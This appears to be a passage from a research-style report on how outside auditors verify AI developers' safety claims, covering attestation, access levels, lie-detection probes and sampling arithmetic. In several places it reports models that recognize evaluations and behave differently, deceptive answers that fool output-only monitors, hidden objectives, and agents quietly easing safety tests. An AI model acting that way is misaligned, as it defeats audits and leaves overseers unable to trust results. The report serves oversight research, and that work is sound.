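How an auditor checks a claim also affects what it can conclude. Rerunning the test gives the auditor the most independence. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the example "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", a public set of harmful requests. Even if an auditor reruns the test and also gets 94%, the model may comply with reworded requests, the developer may have trained it on those prompts, or the scoring may be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models' deceptive answers fooled every monitor that judged only the models' output.

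Some claims are about past events, which an auditor can't rerun but may be able to check against logs. Suppose a developer says that staff reviewed 95% of its monitor's flags within a day. The auditor can compare the time of each flag with the time of its review and calculate the percentage. But the log may omit some flags, and some recorded reviews may have been no more than a single click.

How much an auditor can trust a log depends partly on who could have changed it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 on this basis. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness holds digital fingerprints of them, because any later change would be detectable. Records get 3 if they could not have been fabricated, such as those produced inside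 protected hardware.

A record that nobody altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the maximum size the recording tool allowed. Those records could be authentic but cover only the beginning of each page.

Inspecting the record means reading the underlying files to see whether the developer did what it says it did. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examined a comparison of AI systems that read medical images, including two setups of the Claude model named A and B. The stored files showed that both setups had run the same prompt, so the comparison between them was meaningless, and the audit withdrew it. The audit also withdrew a claim that system B reduced hallucinations, partly because the study had measured disagreement between reports and labels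 without checking the answers against the images. If the files had shown the expected prompts for A and B, a check of the prompts would have passed, but the claim about hallucinations could still have been false.

Some claims are about things people rarely write down. If a developer says that any engineer can halt a training run over a safety concern, the written policy shows only that the rule exists. An auditor can interview engineers separately and ask whether anyone has tried to halt a run and what happened. Even if their answers agree, they may be misleading, because the engineers may fear for their jobs or the only person who tried may have left the company.

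When none of these checks is possible, the auditor has to rely on a company attestation, such as a statement that the auditor's private test questions never entered the model's training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that there are still significant technical barriers to verifying training data disclosures through access to the model. Even an honest attestation could be false, because test questions can enter training data by accident. An attestation makes someone answerable for the statement but gives the auditor no new evidence that it is true.

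### What hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can establish

Hardware attestation can replace some of these promises with proof. It relies on a chip into which the manufacturer has burned secret numbers. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs the hash with a key derived from its secret numbers. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If both checks pass, the outsider can send its data to the chip, which encrypts everything the program holds in memory.

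Google has used this method in a pilot that let outsiders test a model without showing Google their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, AVERI and MLCommons tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential prompts and could not see the model's weights. This protects the questions better than a promise not to keep or train on them.

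*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, says the guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, so the testers still have to trust at least one of them. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud service. Because Google was also the developer, the testers depended more on the chip manufacturers than they would have with an independent cloud. The lowest layers of the chips' software are closed, so outsiders can't inspect them. In this design the testers also receive only overall scores, so they can't read the model's answers to look for scoring mistakes.

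A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it behaves well. If anyone can build the program from public code, an auditor can work out what the fingerprint should be and study what the program does. If the program is secret, the auditor learns only that "something with this digest [fingerprint]" is running, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*. Imamura proposes running the audit tools inside a protected chip as well, so that the chip can certify that the secret program with this fingerprint produced these audit results. The working demonstration only runs a standard security scanner on a Python script.

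Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many such audits and present only the favorable certificates. This is the best-of-ten problem, except that every result is now provably genuine. The auditor can prevent this by specifying in advance which audit the developer must run.

Attestation can also link an audit to the model people use. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the chip computes a fingerprint of the model's weights at startup and signs a statement tying each output to that model, its input and its standing instructions. A customer could use this to confirm that an answer came from the model the auditor tested. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, could serve the same purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes preliminary work that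 uses them to confirm that the weights in use match those an auditor examined.

Suppose a developer proves that a model with a certain fingerprint received 1,000 particular prompts and that a particular scoring program counted 12 harmful answers. An outsider can be confident that this happened. But the prompts may have been too easy, the scoring program may have missed harmful answers, and the model may behave differently on other prompts. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance", even if its evidence earns a top grade.

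### Do test results predict behavior in use?

Most people who read a test result want to know how the model will behave when they use it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* cautions that good benchmark performance does not always mean reliable performance in the real world. One reason is that models may have seen the questions before. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. A double-blind evaluation addresses this leakage, as long as the questions were secret beforehand.

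A model can recognize that it is taking a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". It adds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. This shows that the problem exists, but an auditor who wants to correct a test result also needs to know how often a particular model recognizes a particular test.

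A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model acts harmfully in a share m of cases when it believes it is in real use, and never when it believes it is in a test. Let d be the share of tests that it recognizes as tests, and f the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. The auditor then measures a harm rate of (1 − d)m, while the rate in real use is (1 − f)m. The real rate is higher than the measured one by a factor of

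(1 − f) / (1 − d).

If the model recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, harm is eight times as common in use as in the audit. A measured rate of 1% would then mean a real rate of 8%. The distortion comes from the model's ability to tell tests from real tasks, so if it suspects both equally often, the measured rate is accurate, even if it suspects both often.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how often the model causes harm in tests, rather than in real use. The auditor could estimate how often the model recognizes a test (d) by looking for remarks about being tested in its written reasoning. This gives only a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. If the model recognizes every test, the audit will find no harm, whatever the rate in real use.

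A model that does something harmful in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test, although it might not do the same in real use. A clean result is much harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

An auditor can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real tasks, or it can study transcripts of ordinary work, which involve no test. But transcripts cover only what people have already asked a model to do, so an auditor can't use them to see how a new model will behave before anyone has used it, which is when the developer has to decide whether to release it.

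## How much do access, data and computing power improve an audit?

The conclusions an auditor can reach depend on how much of the model the developer lets it see, how much data it can collect, and how much computing power it has. Auditors and developers have mostly argued about access. An experiment published in November 2026 varied access, data and computing power together, and suggests that deep access is essential for some questions and nearly useless for others.

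### The levels of access

The lowest level is black-box access, where the auditor sees only the model's replies. The auditor can run sets of test questions and try to provoke harmful replies. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least this much access, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

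Output probabilities show how close the model came to replying differently. To a black-box auditor, a "no" with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%. An auditor who sees the probabilities can also search more efficiently for inputs that produce harmful replies, by keeping each change of wording that makes such a reply more likely. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, have a similar raw score called a logit.

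A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. These intermediate numbers are called internal activations. An auditor who has access to them can train a small network, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them, such as those that accompany lies.

An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor can use the same method to find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it.

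Access to a model's weights doesn't let an auditor see the training data, source code or internal documents. Casper and colleagues call access to these materials "outside-the-box" access. It helps an auditor trace a problem to its cause. For example, researchers who read widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked.

The names of these levels are not standardized. Casper and colleagues class output probabilities as "grey-box" access, while Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, note that people sometimes call access to logits "white-box". An audit report therefore needs to list what the auditor saw.

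### An experiment that varied all three resources

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to simulate auditors. They trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer, then scored it on new cases. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its internal activations. They measured computing power by the probe's size, meaning the number of values that could be adjusted in training. For each combination of access, data and probe size, they ran the experiment 64 times with different random choices.

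One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, which can range from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and the probe received between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, with the responses. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

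Access matters little here because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor already sees. What the auditor lacks is enough of them. If it splits n queries evenly between the groups and subtracts one average from the other, the standard error of the result is at most

1/√n.

That is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. Seeing the activations for the same 100 people reveals little about everyone else.

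The evidence that computing power helps in this task is less convincing. The probes had to learn from examples how to estimate a difference that an auditor can calculate by subtraction. With 100 queries, the smallest probes also had so much input that their layers were only one or two units wide.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a larger benefit from access in some fairness audits. Their auditor queried a classifier about one person at a time and stopped once it had enough evidence to decide whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. On Californian census data, one classifier had a true difference of about nine points. The auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries to audit it when it saw only decisions, 2,157 when it saw probabilities and 708 when it saw logits. But the logit audit compared average logits against a separate threshold,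 so part of the reduction may come from testing a different quantity. When the audit compared only men and women who actually had high incomes, an auditor that saw only decisions usually found the same classifier fair, after an average of 2,711 queries, while one that saw logits often reached no verdict.

### Detecting manipulated responses

Goyal and colleagues also studied a task in which the auditor asks about one input and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. The substitute was a similar input for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

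Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how much data they had. Giving probes the logit as well raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The average with all of these was about 0.69, including probes trained on a single query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

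Access to a model's activations can help an auditor detect that the developer ran a different input, even when the output doesn't show it. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application with an income of $30,000, but the developer secretly runs the model on one with an income of $60,000 and returns "approved". Either application could have produced that answer. But the layer nearest the input works directly on the income figure, so its activations reflect $60,000 and don't match the application the auditor sent.

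How much access an auditor needs also depends on how careful the developer is. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes without matching the confidence, the logit alone allowed near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might also falsify the activations, although Goyal and colleagues note that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer.

The experiment probably understates what black-box auditors can do. Each probe judged one response at a time from a classifier it had never seen, and its data were queries to other classifiers. A real auditor could send the same model many similar applications and look for inconsistent answers.

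### Detecting lies by language models

The remaining task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, for example, Llama answered that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's task was to classify the reply as a lie or not, given the question and the reply but not the instruction. Goyal and colleagues trained separate probes for each language model, on 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts.

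These are the average scores across the four models for the largest probes:

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Almost all the benefit of internal access came from one layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) did about as well as the best probes. The benefit of access also varied between language models. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

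The text-only scores understate what a person could do without internal access. The probe received the text as compressed word counts, which don't show whether Bishkek is a city. A human auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught nearly all the lies in this task, because each was a wrong answer to a simple factual question. Internal access is more useful when the auditor can't look up the truth, for example when a model denies knowing something.

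The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model deliberately chose a wrong answer after a user said they wanted help with something harmful, such as building a weapon. On these lies, the Llama probes scored 0.57 with text and output probabilities but 0.49 with full access, which is no better than guessing. For probes with internal access, training on more transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognize the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

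An auditor can easily produce labeled lies by telling a model to lie, but it needs to find lies that the model tells without instruction. The score of 0.67 is therefore a better guide to performance in a real audit than 0.99.

### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. On a chart with access on one axis and data on the other, a sloping curve means an auditor with less access can make up for it with more data. A curve parallel to the access axis means more access makes no difference.

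For Mistral, more data made up for a lack of internal access. The largest probes scored 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and also with 180 transcripts and one internal layer. If the developer of a model like Mistral refuses to share activations, the auditor can get the same result by using about 17 times as many labeled transcripts. For Qwen, more data did not make up for the missing access within the range tested. Probes without internal access scored 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with access to one layer scored 0.98 with 100.

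In the manipulation task, no amount of data could make up for the limited access of probes given only the prediction. In the fairness task, greater access made almost no difference, so auditors would gain very little if a developer offered activations in place of more queries.

An auditor can't draw these curves because that would require every level of access and knowing the right answers in advance. Researchers can only measure them on models they control and hope the pattern holds for others. The differences between Mistral and Qwen suggest that it often won't. Two of the three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the curves describe trained probes, which can't choose follow-up questions or read documents as a human auditor would. Goyal and colleagues describe each score as a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. Their published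 curves may still overstate how well the tested probes perform, because they show the best of the 64 runs.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues did not test access beyond activations, so their results don't measure what weights or training data would add. They cite one test of this, an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025, in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

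This is direct evidence that deeper access can help people find something they were not told to look for. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so its success doesn't show which mattered. Some of the difference may also have come from the teams' skill.

*AuditBench* (2026) gave a similar task to AI agents, which had to discover hidden behaviors in models trained not to confess them. An agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. On one group of models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chatting alone to 46.9% with tools that used the models' internals. On another group, it stayed at about 34%. The most successful tools were black-box ones that helped the agent question the model systematically. This may be because some behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in ordinary replies. The usefulness of access to a model's internals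 depends on the auditor's methods for interpreting them.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets auditors query a model but not see its internals, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, all known outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also argued that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which queries alone can't. For example, if no probe can predict from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't flattering users by adapting its answers to their politics.

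The lie detection results weaken that last argument. The Llama probes were run with full access to the activations and still could not detect lies about weapons questions, so if they had flagged no lies on those questions, that would not have been evidence that the model was honest.

Developers reply that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues quote Google as telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The newer results partly support Google's claim for fairness gaps, where more queries helped more than deeper access did, but contradict it when the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves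 in practice, but this guarantee fails if the developer substitutes answers or the model recognizes that it is being tested.

The security concern is reasonable, since stolen weights could help competitors and criminals. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which ordinary queries extracted training data and revealed features of a model's design. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are common in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem, because some intermediate values could let an auditor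 reconstruct the weights.

The lie detection results suggest a compromise for some audits, in which a developer provides a summary of one layer without releasing any weights. The probes got most of their benefit from such a summary, which contained only 256 numbers per reply. But the small benefit of deeper layers is not a reason to withhold weights or training data, because Goyal and colleagues did not test either.

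## How much can an audit find when most of the evidence goes unread?

An auditor with full access to a developer's records still needs time to read them. In the earlier invented example, a developer has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. Here we assume that it hands over all of them and doesn't try to exploit the auditor's limited time. An auditor that spends ten minutes on each transcript can read 300 in 50 hours, or 0.3% of the total, so what it learns depends on which 300 it reads.

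### Reading at random

If the auditor picks at random, each transcript has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The chance that all 300 are harmless is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the auditor has only a 26% chance of finding at least one harmful transcript. More generally, if a share p of the transcripts is harmful and the auditor reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

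To raise this chance to 95%, the auditor has to read about 3,000 transcripts, which takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The formula doesn't include the total number of transcripts. An auditor who reads 300 transcripts out of a million, with the same one in a thousand harmful, also has a 26% chance of reading at least one harmful transcript. The rarity of harmful transcripts matters far more. If only one of the 100,000 transcripts records an act of sabotage, the auditor's chance of reading it equals the share of transcripts read, so even reading 3,000 gives a chance of only 3%.

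Random sampling works much better for common problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits in which the staff responsible for a piece of research must explain it without AI's help. They worry that understanding will decline generally as AI does more of the work, which would make a large share of these audits fail. The table shows how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure. The last row applies the same formula to the harmful transcripts.

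| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Seventeen audits in a quarter is a modest workload. When failure rates are lower, Bodkin and colleagues advise auditors to look for warning signs, such as data suggesting that no human reviewed the work.

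Auditors who want context may prefer to read whole projects rather than single transcripts, but their chance of finding harm then depends on how it is spread across projects. Suppose the 100,000 transcripts come from 1,000 projects of 100 transcripts each, and the auditor reads three random projects in full. If all the harmful transcripts belong to one project, the chance of finding any of them falls from 26% to 0.3%.

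### What a clean sample shows

About three quarters of all random samples of 300 from this pile contain no harm at all. An auditor who draws one can still work out how common harm could be before a clean sample became implausible. The usual threshold is a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds none harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/n. For a pile of 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, the bound after 300 clean transcripts is 1%, so the pile could still contain 1,000 harmful transcripts, ten times the true number. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the bound is 0.1%. Halving the bound takes twice as much reading, and 99% confidence requires replacing the 3 with 4.6.

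The 95% means that if the true share were above 3/n, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. It is not the probability that the share is below the bound, which would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

An auditor who finds one harmful transcript in a sample of 300 can't estimate the total precisely either. The estimate for the whole pile would be about 333, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to more than 1,800.

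The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful transcript it reads. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Finding no harmful behavior in 300 transcripts is therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to 1% if the auditor catches every case, and up to 2% if it misses half.

### Screening before reading

An auditor can do much better by screening all the transcripts before reading any closely. The screen could be a keyword search, a simple program or an AI model, though how far an auditor can trust an AI model with this job is a separate question. If a screen flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,089 in total.

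Only one in twelve flagged transcripts is harmful, because there are so many harmless transcripts that even a 1% error rate produces hundreds of false alarms. That is still about 83 times the rate in the whole pile, so if the auditor uses its 300 close checks on randomly chosen flagged transcripts, it finds about 25 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.3 without the screen.

The false alarm rate has a larger effect on this number than the share of harmful transcripts the screen catches:

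| Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Total flagged | Harmful ones found in up to 300 close checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 5 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 25 |
| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 27 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 90 |

Raising the share of harmful transcripts that the screen catches from 90% to 99% lets the auditor find only two more. Cutting the screen's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lets the auditor find 65 more, because the auditor then has time to check everything the screen flagged.

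### What the screen misses

The original screen leaves ten harmful transcripts among the 98,911 it does not flag. An auditor that checks only the flagged transcripts will never see these ten. If it also reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, it has a 3% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 25,600, which would take one person about two years.

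The missed transcripts probably also have something in common. A screen that looks for stolen passwords and deleted files will miss an agent that quietly makes a safety test easier to pass, no matter how many times auditors run it. A second screen would catch nine of the remaining ten if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, but none if it missed the same kinds of behavior.

As with a developer's own monitor, the flags alone don't show how many cases the screen missed. If the auditor checks all 1,089 flagged transcripts and finds 90 harmful ones, the pile may contain 100 harmful transcripts, of which the screen caught 90%, or 900, of which it caught 10%. The number of flags would be almost the same either way. If the screen caught only 10%, reading a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts would reveal at least one missed case more than 90% of the time. But finding none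 wouldn't confirm that the screen is good, because there could still be almost 1,000 missed cases among the unflagged transcripts. Planting known cases gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate, provided they resemble the real ones.

### A limit on what screening can add

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a mathematical limit on how much a screen can increase what an auditor learns. The title refers to the amount of uncertainty that someone with limited attention can remove in a given period. In the model, a decision-maker screens K items and closely checks at most B of them. A share p of the items is informative, meaning that a close check would reveal something about the question at hand. The gain in information is at most

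B × I × (p + 0.59 × √(JK/B)).

I is the number of bits of information that a close check of one informative item provides about the question. J measures the screen's quality as the number of bits that one screening result provides about whether an item is informative. The constant 0.59 is the square root of (ln 2)/2.

The part in brackets is an upper limit on the hit rate, the share of closely checked items that are informative. Random reading has a hit rate of p, and the square-root term is the most that screening can add. The screen provides at most JK bits of information about all the items together. Even if all of it goes toward choosing the B items for close checks, that is at most JK/B bits per checked item. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that raising the hit rate by an amount d takes at least 2d²/ln 2 bits per checked item. Solving for d gives the square-root term.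 Screening four times as many items therefore at most doubles what screening adds.

This is an upper bound and shouldn't be used to predict how many harmful transcripts an auditor will find. For the screen that flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless transcripts, J is about 0.0055 bits, roughly half of what a perfect screen would give. With K at 100,000 and B at 300, the bound allows about 238 hits, but the pile contains only 100 harmful transcripts and the auditor can expect to find 25. You also gives an exact rule for the best achievable number, which is to rank the items by their probability of being informative and add up the probabilities of the top B. Here each flagged transcript has an 8.3% probability of being harmful, so reading 300 of them should find about 25.

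The model assumes that nobody shapes the items to fool the screen, though a developer that knew how the auditor screened could do so. It also assumes that whether an item is informative is independent of the answer to the auditor's question. The model is therefore better suited to finding out what agents did in harmful cases than to estimating how many such cases there are.

### Why the highest scores matter most

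Many screens give each item a score instead of a flag, so the auditor can start with the highest. When the auditor can check only a tiny share of the items, the average quality of the scores matters less than how far the top scores (the tail of the distribution) stand out from the rest.

For a weak screen, You shows that the hit rate improves in proportion to how many standard deviations the checked items' scores average above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top one in a hundred average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one in a thousand average 3.4. Screening ten times as many items for each close check therefore increases the benefit by only about a quarter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme scores are much more common, the same step can more than double the benefit. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, the two averages are 6.1 and 13.1.

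A screen with a heavy tail identifies a few items with high confidence, even if it gives little information about the rest. For example, a program might look only for agents that log in to a server with someone else's password. If it identifies 30 of the 100 harmful transcripts with no false alarms, the auditor finds 30 cases in 30 close checks, more than it could expect from 300 checks with the original screen. But the program doesn't help the auditor find the other 70, so most of the harm can go undiscovered even when every close check finds a case.

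You suggests a practical test for whether to keep screening. If doubling the number of screened items doesn't noticeably improve the best few candidates, further screening probably won't help much.

### Evidence that is damning only in combination

So far each transcript has been harmful or harmless on its own, but some misconduct shows up only when someone compares two documents. In an invented case, a maintenance note records that the monitor on one server was off from 3 to 10 March. A schedule shows that agents with access to model weights worked on that server on 7 March. Neither document is alarming on its own, but together they contradict a claim that the developer monitors all such work.

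A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs. Checking every pair for contradictions, at one minute each, would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. If a contradiction involves three documents, there are about 166 million combinations to check.

Random reading is also less likely to find evidence that looks suspicious only when two documents are read together. An auditor who reads 300 of the 1,000 documents has a 30% chance of reading any particular one, but only a 9% chance of reading both documents in a particular pair. Even a team that reads everything can miss the connection, because if five people divide the documents evenly at random, the same person gets both only about one time in five. A screen that scores documents one at a time will rank both low, since neither looks suspicious by itself. You's paper lists dependence between pieces of evidence among the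 things the model leaves out.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes a similar problem for people who monitor AI in operation. They gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in, and they do this less well when the cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

An auditor can cut the number of comparisons by grouping documents that mention the same thing. If the 1,000 documents concern 100 servers, with ten documents each, comparing only documents about the same server leaves 4,500 pairs, which take 75 hours at a minute per pair. Grouping by server would find the gap in monitoring, but it would miss a contradiction between documents about different servers, and it depends on the developer using the same name for a server throughout. It also requires the auditor to know beforehand which details could matter, which is often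 difficult for an outsider.

### Learning how an unfamiliar system works

The figure of ten minutes per transcript assumes that the reader already knows what an agent was allowed to do, what the internal tools are called and which servers contain sensitive material. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts the ability to understand the research process as part of an organization's capacity for oversight, alongside labor and monitoring tools. New auditors have to spend part of their time gaining that understanding before they can use the rest well.

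Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to need the same kind of introduction as new technical staff, with access to documentation, training materials and source code. They conclude that outside auditors have to work with a developer for an extended period. They consider two months a reasonable time for employees to rebuild the understanding lost when they take over an important system from a departed colleague. Outsiders would probably need at least as long.

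The time spent learning a system matters most in short audits. In six weeks, the planned length of Transluce's work at OpenAI, one person could read 1,440 transcripts at ten minutes each. If learning the system takes four of those weeks, that person can read only 480. If none of the transcripts shows a problem, the upper bound on the problem's rate is then about 0.6% instead of 0.2%. Adding people doesn't shorten the learning period, because each of them has to learn the system too.

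Spending four weeks learning the system can still be worthwhile. An auditor that skips this step can read 1,440 transcripts instead of 480, but if it recognizes only 30% of the harmful ones rather than 90%, it would find the same number, because 30% of 1,440 and 90% of 480 are both 432. If learning the system more than triples the share of harmful transcripts the auditor recognizes, it will find more of them despite reading fewer transcripts. The untrained auditor is also likely to overstate its result, since it doesn't know what it is missing and will report a bound of 0.2% when 0.7% would be right.

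Auditors usually learn about a system from the people who built it, but those people may understand less of it than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. That is one person's remark, but they also cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. If nobody at the company can explain a system, the auditor has to work it out from the code and records, which takes longer.

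### Deciding what is worth knowing

An auditor can use sampling arithmetic to work out how much reading a question requires, but not to decide which questions deserve the effort. Economists study that choice in the theory of rational inattention, which goes back to *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003). Sims modeled people whose observations can affect their actions only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information, so they can't take in all the facts even when those facts are in front of them.

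In the standard version, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain it, people choose what to learn so as to maximize

expected benefit of the decision − λ × information processed.

The theory measures information the same way as J in the screening bound, and λ is the penalty for processing one unit of it. It assumes people can choose any kind of information, including a rough answer to exactly the question they care about. They still make mistakes, but they choose which ones to guard against.

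What an auditor should read therefore depends on what it has to decide. If it would object to a release only when more than 1% of transcripts are harmful, 300 clean ones may be enough. Reading 2,700 more would take 450 hours and lower the bound to 0.1%, but wouldn't change the decision. If it would object at 0.1%, the first 300 do little to settle the decision. The 3/n rule gives the same bounds in both cases, so an auditor can't use it alone to tell whether the extra reading is worthwhile.

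Attention also depends on what the auditor already believes. In one of the examples that Maćkowiak and colleagues work through, a manager sets a price without knowing the market conditions exactly. In a simplified form, the best level of attention, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is

1 − λ/(2rσ²), or 0 if this is negative.

Here r is how harmful mistakes are and σ² is the manager's uncertainty before looking. If λ and r are both 1, an uncertainty of 2 justifies an attention level of 0.75, an uncertainty of 1 justifies 0.5, and an uncertainty of 0.5 or less justifies none. Likewise, an auditor who is already fairly confident in a developer may reasonably stop looking, and then won't find out if that confidence is misplaced. The review notes that wrong beliefs can do more damage under rational inattention because they also distort what people choose to examine.

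The theory fits some parts of an audit better than others. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of available information, and less well for new, one-time decisions. The first audit of an unfamiliar company is closer to a one-time decision. They also say that a model with a fixed cost per observation better suits an oil prospector who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well. Reading a transcript closely is much like drilling a well, because the auditor spends the whole ten minutes even if it wanted to know only one thing. Interviews are closer to the theory's assumptions, because the auditor can ask exactly what it wants to know.

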